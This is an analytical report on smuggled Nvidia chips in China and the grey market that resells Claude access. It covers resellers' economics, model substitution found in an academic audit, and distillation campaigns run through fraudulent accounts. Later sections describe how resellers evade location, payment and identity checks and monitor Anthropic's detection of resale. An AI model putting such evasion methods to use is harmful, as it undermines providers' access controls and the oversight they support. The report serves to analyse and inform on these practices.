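C4ADS also looked at the Chinese end of the chain, which American court cases seldom reach. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without credentials, and most of the buyers had links to the Chinese government and its defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one of Lui's servers.

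These sums are much smaller than those in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so a search for Nvidia would miss a chip that a smuggler had labelled an "adapter", as prosecutors say happened in New York. Its findings are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips than of how many there are. Eight chips are too few for a university laboratory to train a leading AI model, but enough to run one or simulate a weapon.

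### Nvidia's position, and the mark-up

In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, an Nvidia spokesperson calls diversion "a losing proposition across the board", since the company provides no service or support for diverted systems and considers enforcement effective. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that China has more than enough chips of its own for military use.

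The claim about data centres has some support. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, doubts that schemes like Hao Global's could supply the hundred thousand or more chips that a leading AI company needs in one place, though he thinks smaller numbers may reach research institutes or the military. But the alleged Supermicro diversions were much larger, and Chinese customers plainly want Nvidia's chips even without its support, because they pay extra for them.

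Epoch AI estimates that the chips usually resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A broker named in news reports as Leslie Zhou bought about 2,000 H100s' worth of equipment for $50 million and sold it for $103 million. Another, called Mike, bought 4,800 H100s' worth for $180 million and sold it for $230 million. A third, William, arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s' worth for $120 million. The Chinese price was between $48,000 and $52,000 a chip in all three deals, so Zhou seems to have made more per chip than Mike because he paid less for them, not because his customers were more desperate.

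William's order was so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a report that Epoch AI quotes. The staff wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was installed properly. An inspection for that purpose would not necessarily reveal who was going to use it.

### Legal to sell, and legal to rent

Epoch AI notes that selling an export-controlled chip is not illegal within China. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chip wherever it goes, but Chinese courts do not enforce American licences, and a seller in Shenzhen who never travels abroad has little to fear from American prosecutors. The same chip can therefore be a black-market good when it leaves Malaysia and a grey-market good when it is sold in Shenzhen.

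This is why sellers can operate fairly openly. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Chinese buyers can search for smuggled chips online, whereas a wartime butcher could not advertise illegal meat and had to sell it to customers who knew him. Most of the risk in the chip trade falls on people further up the supply chain.

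China has its own reasons to limit the trade. It restricted imports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American rules, after the United States allowed its sale again. CyberScoop, citing the Financial Times, reports that officials in Beijing also considered making companies explain why they needed an H200 instead of a Chinese chip. If Beijing enforced such limits against smuggled chips too, sellers in China would face risks they now avoid.

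According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally allow customers to rent chips that stay abroad, as long as the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not prohibited. The House of Representatives' bill of January 2026 would change that.

A company that wants to train a model may do just as well renting chips abroad as owning them, since it can send the finished weights home over the internet. But renting leaves the United States with considerably more control. An inspector can still find a rented chip, and the data centre can cut the customer off if the rules change, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for its new owner until it wears out.

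Ownership can also make diversion harder to identify. The Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some then leased or sold the chips to companies in South-East Asia. Whether any of this is diversion depends on who ended up using the chips, and where.

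### Counting from reported diversions

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China, and compared the results. One counts chips diverted from lawful supply chains, and the other counts smuggled chips that have reached owners in China. Neither includes rented chips.

The supply-side calculation starts with 12 cases from indictments and news reports. They cover about 157,000 chips, or roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent figure is larger because many of the chips were B200s, each of which Epoch AI counts as about two and a half H100s. It counts the older A100 as less than a third of an H100. The Supermicro case, based on an indictment, accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, based on a gap in an inventory, accounts for 111,000. Together they make up 89 per cent of the total.

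Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a middle value of 80 per cent. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has been discovered.

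A simplified calculation takes the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000, and half of the Megaspeed figure is about 56,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 192,000. Eighty per cent of that is about 153,000 H100-equivalents. The final result depends on the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
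| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI ran thousands of such calculations, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result was about 530,000, and 90 per cent lay between 180,000 and 1.6 million. The table covers nearly the same span by changing only the detection rate, by far the most important guess in the model.

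The guess is based on little evidence. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 per cent partly because investigators detect roughly a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. Its report gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. In the simplified calculation, using the note's range raises the lower end of the estimate from 191,000 to 255,000 and leaves the upper end unchanged.

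Dividing by a single rate also assumes that the undetected schemes are, on average, like the detected ones. Large schemes may be easier to notice, since a company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers is more likely to attract auditors than a student with six chips in a suitcase. If most of the large schemes have already been detected, the true total is lower than the division gives.

Megaspeed affects the estimate nearly as much. Excluding the company lowers the simplified total at a 25 per cent detection rate from 612,000 to about 430,000, while assuming that all of its 50,000 chips went to China raises the total to about 790,000. One audit of Megaspeed's data centres could therefore narrow the estimate more than a dozen prosecutions the size of Hao Global's.

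The EarthMade case is a small test of the method. It became public five months after Epoch AI published, and it concerns shipments from 2023 and 2024 that were not on the list under that name. A case like this is to be expected if much of the diversion in those years was still undetected, but it cannot show whether the undetected share was half or nine-tenths.

### Counting from sellers in China

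The calculation from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, a range from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. That second range is so wide because the evidence is a handful of interviews. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

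If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, figures near the middle of both ranges, the market would handle 120,000 chips a year. Some Chinese companies import chips without going through a seller. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the market, which raises the total to 146,000. If five of the 75 sellers each sold 12,000 chips instead of 1,600, the market's sales would rise by 52,000.

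Such sellers seem to exist. The United States required licences for the H20 from April to July 2025, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in that period. One company, Gate of the Era, sold nearly $400 million worth. Epoch AI therefore allows for sellers who moved chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year during those months. Journalists published fewer counts of sellers for the rest of 2025, so Epoch AI widened its estimate of their number to between 20 and 200.

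For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods' estimates agree reasonably well, but they are not fully independent because several brokers appear in the evidence for both. Supermicro servers were also prominent among the goods that the Financial Times found on sale, and some of those may have been the machines that prosecutors later described in the indictment.

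### How 530,000 and 700,000 became 660,000

Epoch AI combined the two results by repeatedly drawing one number from each and averaging them, with more weight on the diversion side because its evidence includes specific quantities from indictments. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, despite the extra weight on the diversion side.

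A small example shows why. Suppose each method is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, so that its median is 500,000. Averaging one draw from each method gives nine equally likely combinations, and the median of those averages is 850,000, which comes from pairing 200,000 with 1.5 million. The median rises because a single very high draw pulls up the average of any pair it belongs to. The range also narrows, because an average of 1.5 million now requires two high draws.

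Averaging treats the two methods' errors as unrelated and somewhat inflates the central estimate. Choosing the total most compatible with both results would probably give around 600,000. That difference is small compared with the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but it is a reason not to treat 660,000 as precise.

Epoch AI estimates that China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. If another 660,000 were smuggled in, they made up a little over a third of the total. The share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the range and well over half at the top. The 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Leakage on that scale would have been unremarkable in wartime petrol rationing, but it matters more here because the smuggled chips went to a country that could get few others.

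### Other estimates

Before Epoch AI, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS how many chips reached China illegally in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then used their figure as a starting point for 2025. The table gives each estimate's median and 90 per cent range, in thousands of H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
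| 2024 | 103 (13–599) | | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | | 452 (194–1,300), building on CNAS | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates of how many chips arrived are closer than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, against 378,000 for the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined. The rest of the gap comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67 per cent and a larger share of the weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both support a large share of B200s.

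All three ranges overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than three independent studies would provide, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS. If journalists in 2024 misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates share some of the error.

### After 2025

None of these estimates covers 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for the H200. That should make smuggling that chip less profitable, much as extra legal sugar would cut a grocer's illegal profit. The United States did not do the same for Blackwell chips. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained a model on Blackwell chips.

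EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow, but found the direction hard to predict. For example, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether buyers had gone back to smugglers.

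## Who resells access to AI models, and why do they charge less than the official price?

Smuggled chips usually cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but Chinese developers often pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for access to Claude. Resellers can charge less because they rarely pay the official price themselves. They use flat-rate subscriptions, free trial credits, discounts that Anthropic meant for other people, and sometimes stolen payment cards. Some also supply a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered.

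### Account merchants, transfer stations and shops

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a trade that begins with account merchants, who register or buy accounts in bulk. Other specialists sell them foreign phone numbers and payment cards, recruit people to pass identity checks, or study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects resale. Transfer stations get accounts from these suppliers, spread customers' requests across them, and replace the ones that Anthropic closes. Secondary sellers buy access wholesale from the stations and resell it in smaller amounts on shopping sites such as Taobao.

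The resellers' customers include students, professors, programmers and companies. Some of them build the model into their own products, so someone using a Chinese app may be sending questions to Claude through three or four businesses without knowing it.

Nobody has a good count of the resellers. In *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, a column for ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026) cites an estimate from The Information of thousands to tens of thousands. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, the software engineer Lenhard (2026) ranks 49 transfer stations by discount. The two figures are compatible if most resellers are small shops that buy from a few large stations.

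The larger operators use business contracts as well as pools of personal accounts. According to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which also draws on The Information, some set up companies in South-East Asia, the Middle East or the United States. These companies sign contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Claude.

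Reselling access can be legitimate. Qian contrasts the transfer stations with OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many companies' models under open agreements with those companies. OpenRouter charges standard rates, as expected of a business that pays for the access it resells.

### One yuan for a dollar of usage

In Qian's study, resellers usually charge 1 yuan for usage that costs $1 from Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, a customer pays 100 yuan, or about $14, for $100 worth of usage, a discount of about 86 per cent. A reseller who bought that usage at the official price would lose about $86.

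For heavy users, a subscription is cheaper than paying metered rates. Anthropic's largest personal plan costs a flat $200 a month and gives them tokens worth far more than that at metered rates. Resellers divide one such plan among many customers by giving each an hourly quota. The $200 fee is 1,400 yuan, so a reseller who charges 1 yuan for each dollar of metered usage breaks even after selling $1,400 worth.

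The table compares possible sources for a sale of $100 worth of usage. The assumptions are that a fully used plan yields $2,000 worth of usage a month, that a new account costs a merchant 40 cents to create and comes with $5 of free credit, and that the cheaper model costs a twentieth as much as the one ordered. Only the $5 credit figure comes from Qian. The table excludes the cost of servers and staff.

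| Source of $100 worth of usage | Cost to the reseller | Profit at a price of $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Official metered price | $100 | –$86 |
| Shared subscription, fully used | $10 | $4 |
| Shared subscription, half used | $20 | –$6 |
| Free credits from 20 new accounts | $8 | $6 |
| A cheaper model under the better one's name | $5 | $9 |
| Accounts paid for with stolen cards | Almost nothing | About $14 |

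A reseller profits from a shared subscription only if it is heavily used. Anthropic can offer a flat price because most subscribers leave part of their allowance unused, much as some drivers left petrol coupons unspent. The reseller sells that unused part to other people, so Anthropic has to supply more computing power than it expected.

Resellers also buy unused quotas from other people's accounts and use discounts for companies and universities. Stolen cards give the largest margin, because the cardholder or the provider bears the loss. Qian could not determine how much of the supply comes from theft, though she thinks the thieves and the other suppliers probably share some staff and equipment.

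Some sellers charge far less than 1 yuan per dollar of usage. Lenhard found a package with $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $61. The customer pays 0.13 yuan, or just under 2 cents, for each dollar of usage, though Lenhard mixes up the units and describes this as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent. The median discount at the cheapest station on his list is 97.8 per cent. At 0.13 yuan per dollar, a reseller would have to get about $11,000 worth of usage from a $200 plan to break even. A price that low suggests stolen cards, substituted models or some other source of income, unless the operator plans to disappear before customers have used what they paid for.

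### Why petrol sold above its legal price and Claude sells below

Wartime sugar sold above its ceiling price because the supply was fixed. Even stolen coupons, though they cost thieves almost nothing, sold for about what they were worth to buyers because the thieves' competitors could not produce more sugar.

Unlike a seller of rationed goods, a transfer station can increase its supply by opening more accounts, since Anthropic does not ration usage to a set total. If one station charges 3 yuan per dollar, another can undercut it with a shared subscription at 2 yuan, and competition pushes the price down towards what the accounts cost. The official price is also Anthropic's own choice rather than a ceiling, and resellers can charge as little as they can afford to.

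Chips are more like rationed sugar than resold access is, because a smuggler has to buy every chip, usually at something near the normal price, and cannot sell the same one to 20 customers. A smuggler who works in the United States also risks prison, whereas a transfer station usually loses only an account it can replace. Customers for resold access can also use a Chinese model legally and cheaply instead. Many prefer Claude for writing code, according to IANS, but there is presumably a limit to how much extra they would pay for it.

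The discount is smaller than it looks. When a programmer works with Claude, the software sends much of the same text again with every request. Anthropic charges very little for text that the model has recently processed, but a transfer station that keeps switching accounts loses this saving, so the customer pays the station's full rate each time. Suppose that 90 per cent of a job's tokens are repeats and that Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal rate for them. A job that would cost $100 without the saving then costs $19 from Anthropic and $14 from the transfer station, a discount of about a quarter.

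The station can also overstate how many tokens a job used. If it bills the same customer for three tokens for every two used, the price rises to $21, more than Anthropic would have charged. Qian notes that an outsider can hardly tell deliberate overbilling from waste caused by switching accounts.

### Are customers' conversations the real product?

Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals" because a transfer station can profit from the same customer in three ways. It can earn a margin on access, substitute a cheaper model or inflate the bill, and store the questions, answers and code that pass through it. These records are valuable for training other models because they show engineers working on real problems and often reveal which answers were right.

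Several developers said on Chinese forums that the cheap access serves only to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. In May 2026 Qian described this claim as unverified. She found collections of Claude's answers of unclear origin on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. They could have come from a transfer station or from anyone else with an account.

Better evidence appeared that September. 안 reports that Anthropic accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying conversations with Claude from a data vendor, which had obtained them from users of resale services. If the accusation is true, at least one such sale took place, but the claim that resellers systematically sell their records is still unverified.

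Low prices also do not show whether resellers make money by selling records of usage. If Lenhard's cheapest seller used shared subscriptions that cost $10 per $100 of usage, it would lose about $8 on every $100 worth it sold, and would have to sell the records of that usage for at least $8 to break even. It would need no income from records if it paid with stolen cards.

### An audit of unofficial sellers

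Customers cannot see which model answers them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether customers get the model they pay for. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for "shadow APIs", services that sell access through their own accounts, get around regional restrictions, and do not publish where their supply comes from.

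The search began with papers from two large AI conferences held in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers that came with code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated this with every new address until no more turned up. They found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

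The performance tests covered only three of the 17 services, labelled A, E and H. The researchers chose them because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek at each service, 24 combinations in all. They put the same questions to the official API and the unofficial one and averaged the results of three runs.

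All eight models answered questions from a mathematics competition and a set of postgraduate-level science questions. Three also took tests based on American medical licensing exams and tests of legal reasoning. The researchers then used two methods to try to identify the models. A "fingerprint" test compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models. A statistical test checks whether two sets of answers are likely to come from the same model running in the same way. The table gives the results for each service.

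| | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in mathematics and science, in percentage points | 9.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Average loss in medicine and law, in percentage points | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Models that failed the fingerprint test, out of 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Comparisons that failed the statistical test, out of 22 | 19 | 7 | 14 |

On the medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the three unofficial services. In law, its score was 40 to 43 points lower through the unofficial services. The other two models came much closer to their official scores, so Gemini-2.5-flash accounts for nearly all of the average loss in both subjects at all three services.

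The medical result is poor evidence of model swapping, though Qian and 안 both cite it as an example. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services supplied the real model but saved money by switching off or cutting short the reasoning it does before answering. The three services also agreed with the official API on nearly the same share of the medical questions, from 49.57 to 49.65 per cent. Three services cheating independently would be unlikely to produce such similar results, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting.

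The fingerprints of other models are better evidence of substitution. Services A and E advertised OpenAI's GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Service H advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of another small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B. At two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like the company's ordinary model.

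In four of the 11 failures, however, the match was a newer or larger model from the same maker. Service H, for example, sold GPT-5-mini, but its answers looked like those of the full GPT-5. A seller has little reason to cheat by supplying a newer or larger model, so either the test confused two similar models or the service sent requests to whichever model it had available. In a trial on six services whose models the researchers knew, the fingerprint test gave a false alarm 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. It may be less accurate for pairs of models outside the trial.

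The audit did not test Claude, and the services did not always charge less than the official price. Service A charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times Google's price for an older Gemini model, while service H charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini. The audit shows that some unofficial sellers supply something other than what they advertise, but it does not measure how often this happens among stations that sell Claude for a tenth of the official price.

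Zhang and colleagues also found no relation between price and accuracy, and concluded that paying more doesn't protect customers. Their 24 combinations from three sellers are too few to support that conclusion, because a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. But customers would still be unwise to rely on price, because service A charged the full price of GPT-5 for what looks like a small free model.

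### Fatty steaks and diluted models

Wartime butchers and petrol dealers cut quality because they could not legally raise prices. Transfer stations face no legal price cap, but they cut quality to advertise lower prices than their competitors. Chinese developers call this *chanshui*, or watering down.

A programmer who orders Anthropic's best model and gets a weaker one may not notice on easy tasks, whereas a housewife could at least see the fat on a steak before she paid. In the CISPA study, the small Qwen model scored 42.9 per cent on the science questions, close to the 44.6 per cent scored by the model it seemed to replace. On the harder mathematics competition, it scored 3.3 per cent, against 14.4 per cent for the other model.

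Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose an honest station needs 3 yuan per dollar to supply the real model and a dishonest one needs 1. If customers cannot tell them apart, few will pay the extra 2 yuan, and the honest station has to cheat or close. Some of the deep discount may therefore reflect customers' doubts about what they are buying.

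Customers can check a model more easily than they could check meat, because they can save its answers and compare them with those from the official API. Websites that test resellers in this way have begun to appear, and some resellers now display badges for passing a check. The badges mean little if a reseller can recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

### Distillation through resold accounts

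A company that distils Claude can train its own model on Claude's answers and also have Claude grade that model's work. If the company cannot buy Claude legitimately, it can do both through a reseller.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says the companies gained access through commercial resale services and used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

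According to an analysis by Just Security, DeepSeek focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, Moonshot on reasoning and the use of software tools, and MiniMax on programming. The resale network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek eleven days earlier in a memo to a House of Representatives committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 23 April the White House warned in its own memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

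Anthropic's later accusations involve larger numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba between April and June. By September, 안 reports, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and had accused seven companies in total. The two counts cover different periods, and Anthropic may have found traffic in the summer that it had missed earlier.

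These totals look less conspicuous when divided by the number of accounts. The first three companies averaged under 700 exchanges per account, and Alibaba averaged about 1,150, by the count in the letter. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or between five and six a day per account. A programmer can easily send more than that in a morning, so to detect this activity a provider has to recognise that the accounts are connected.

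Anthropic alleges that those Moonshot requests were real questions from Moonshot's customers, which the company secretly forwarded to Claude, keeping the answers for training. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same. A person who asked Moonshot's Kimi a question could get a reply from Claude under Kimi's name. This reverses the usual substitution, because the customer received a more expensive model than the one advertised. Forwarding real questions also gave the companies more varied training material than invented questions would have, and made the traffic harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

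### Distillers and ordinary customers

Qian describes the resale market as a large trade that operates openly and serves anyone who wants a better programming tool than they can get legally. In her account, Chinese laboratories trying to copy American models are a small part of this trade, and most buyers have no interest in building a competing model. She thinks Anthropic and the White House both misunderstand the market when they describe it as something a few Chinese laboratories designed to copy American models.

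Her study relies on informal conversations and online posts by people in the trade, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that nobody has independently verified some of its claims. She notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. Much of that could be Chinese traffic passing through servers there, but Singapore also has many technology companies.

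Her objection and Anthropic's accusation can both be correct, because a transfer station can have mostly ordinary customers even if much of its traffic is distillation. Suppose a station has 10,000 ordinary customers who each send 500 requests a month, and one laboratory that sends 5 million for distillation. More than 99.9 per cent of the station's customers are then ordinary users, but half its traffic is distillation.

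The network with 20,000 accounts may have carried a mixture of distillation and unrelated requests simply because it sold to both laboratories and students, as any busy transfer station does. Anthropic instead takes the mixture as a deliberate attempt to hide the distillation. The mixture disguises the laboratory's requests in either case. But if Qian is right, the network would survive the loss of its largest customer, and closing it would mainly inconvenience people who were not distilling anything.

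China's commerce ministry rejected the complaint about distillation in September, a day after three American security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies. According to 안, who discloses that he works with MiniMax on its Korean sales, the ministry said that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened to respond if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Fortune (2026) had already compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models.

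China's internet regulator took the accusations more seriously. It questioned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안 suspects that the regulator was more worried about Chinese data going abroad than about copying. Anthropic said that the forwarded requests included surveillance footage from Chengdu and material from a local police system.

### Where "$2 billion from grey users" comes from

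On 10 November 2026, BFM.ru's *«Серые» пользователи Claude принесли Anthropic более 2 млрд долларов* (2026) reported that "grey" users of Claude, people in countries where access is forbidden, had brought Anthropic more than $2 billion. According to Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026), the Moscow newspaper Vedomosti calculated this by taking 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's $33.24 billion revenue for January to September, which gives $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

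The percentages come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in the filing they instead cover customers whose use broke the company's rules, up to the time when Anthropic limited or ended their access, and that the filing does not identify those customers. Lenta.ru says the warning signs included unauthorised resale and activity from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. But an American spammer also breaks Anthropic's rules, and the estimate does not separate such customers from users in China.

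The figure of "more than $2 billion" also holds only in the upper half of the range, since 6 per cent of the revenue is $1.99 billion. The filing has no separate figure for blocked regions. Revenue from those regions could be well below the estimated total if most of the violations were of other kinds, or above it if Anthropic has missed enough resellers. The company expects the estimate to change as its monitoring improves.

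Revenue does not measure leakage well. When a reseller pays $200 for a subscription and sells $2,000 worth of usage from it, Anthropic records only the $200, not what customers paid the reseller. Free credits produce usage but no revenue, and Anthropic may have to refund a payment made with a stolen card.

The number of closed accounts is no better a measure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, again for violations of every kind. The 24,000 accounts in the February accusation would be less than 2 per cent of that total.

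Vedomosti also estimated the Russian trade in foreign models through Chinese resellers at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, or between $1 million and $2 million. Over nine months, that is less than $20 million. Even if all of it had reached Anthropic, it would have been about 1 per cent of the reported $2 billion.

### What this revenue does to a provider's incentives

Anthropic sets the restrictions on Claude and also collects money from people who get around them, whereas the Office of Price Administration earned nothing when a driver used a forged coupon. Anthropic records the revenue as it provides the service, so a reseller who goes undetected for three months adds three months of sales to its accounts.

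How much Anthropic gains or loses from a reseller depends on how the reseller pays. Suppose that computing costs Anthropic 40 cents for each dollar of usage at the official price. If a front company buys $2,000 of usage at metered rates, Anthropic earns $1,200 after computing costs. If a transfer station gets the same usage from a $200 subscription, Anthropic loses $600. A provider that cared only about profit would therefore close the shared subscriptions quickly and do little to investigate the front company, although both could be serving the same customers in China.

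Anthropic's revenue in those nine months included $26.3 billion from metered and usage-based sales and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026). The filing does not show how the 5 to 7 per cent divides between the two. Enforcement will be expensive if most of it was metered, but may save money if most of it came from shared subscriptions.

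*Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Six per cent of that revenue would be about $1 billion. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows. A company with idle computers it has already paid for has a strong reason to keep every paying customer. When computing is short, as it often has been, those customers use capacity that Anthropic could sell to someone else.

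Anthropic also has reasons to act against resellers. Distillation helps its competitors, and it could lose more from that than it earns from any reseller. There is also a political risk. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) cites the filing's warning that future American rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China or require it to install stricter controls. A record of tolerating resale would make such rules more likely.

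Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September 2026, just before it filed to sell shares. It told investors to expect the affected portion of its revenue to fall and warned that this could slow its growth. These actions suggest that Anthropic is trying to enforce its rules, though experts cited by Lenta.ru think the coming share sale was probably the reason for the stricter checks.

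A falling share would be ambiguous, because Anthropic makes the estimate itself and can count only the violators it identifies. The share would fall if resellers gave up, but also if they got better at hiding or Anthropic searched less thoroughly. Anthropic counts payments from violators it never identifies as ordinary revenue.

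## Can access to a model be confined to approved people?

A provider trying to shut out resellers and their customers has to decide whom to serve from a few facts about each account. Anthropic looks at where the account connects from, how the holder pays, who owns the company and, for some customers, whether a face matches a passport. Each check excludes some people, but a go-between can often pass it for a customer.

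### What each gate checks

A location gate compares the customer's internet address with a list of permitted countries, so a question from Shanghai is accepted if it arrives through a transfer station in Singapore. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that users can easily disguise their location and that the registration form has no field for nationality.

A provider can tell which bank issued a payment card and usually in which country. This is an obstacle for a student in Shanghai who has only a Chinese card, and it helps explain why resellers who take yuan have so many customers. It is less of an obstacle for the reseller, who needs only one working foreign card.

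Anthropic's September 2025 rule bars companies controlled from unsupported regions, and gives majority ownership as one example of control. If a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a California start-up, the Beijing company's indirect share of the start-up is only 36 per cent. But it controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership, though its emphasis on control suggests that the start-up is barred.

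Anthropic also has to find out who a company's shareholders are. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks the person filling in the form for photo identification. A registration number leads to a public list of owners in some countries but to very little in others. Even a complete and accurate list would not show whether a company with acceptable owners resells its access.

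Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs in its photo check, which makes it harder to use a picture of a stranger's document. A willing accomplice with a real passport can still pass, and Tom's Hardware reports that resellers' suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to do this.

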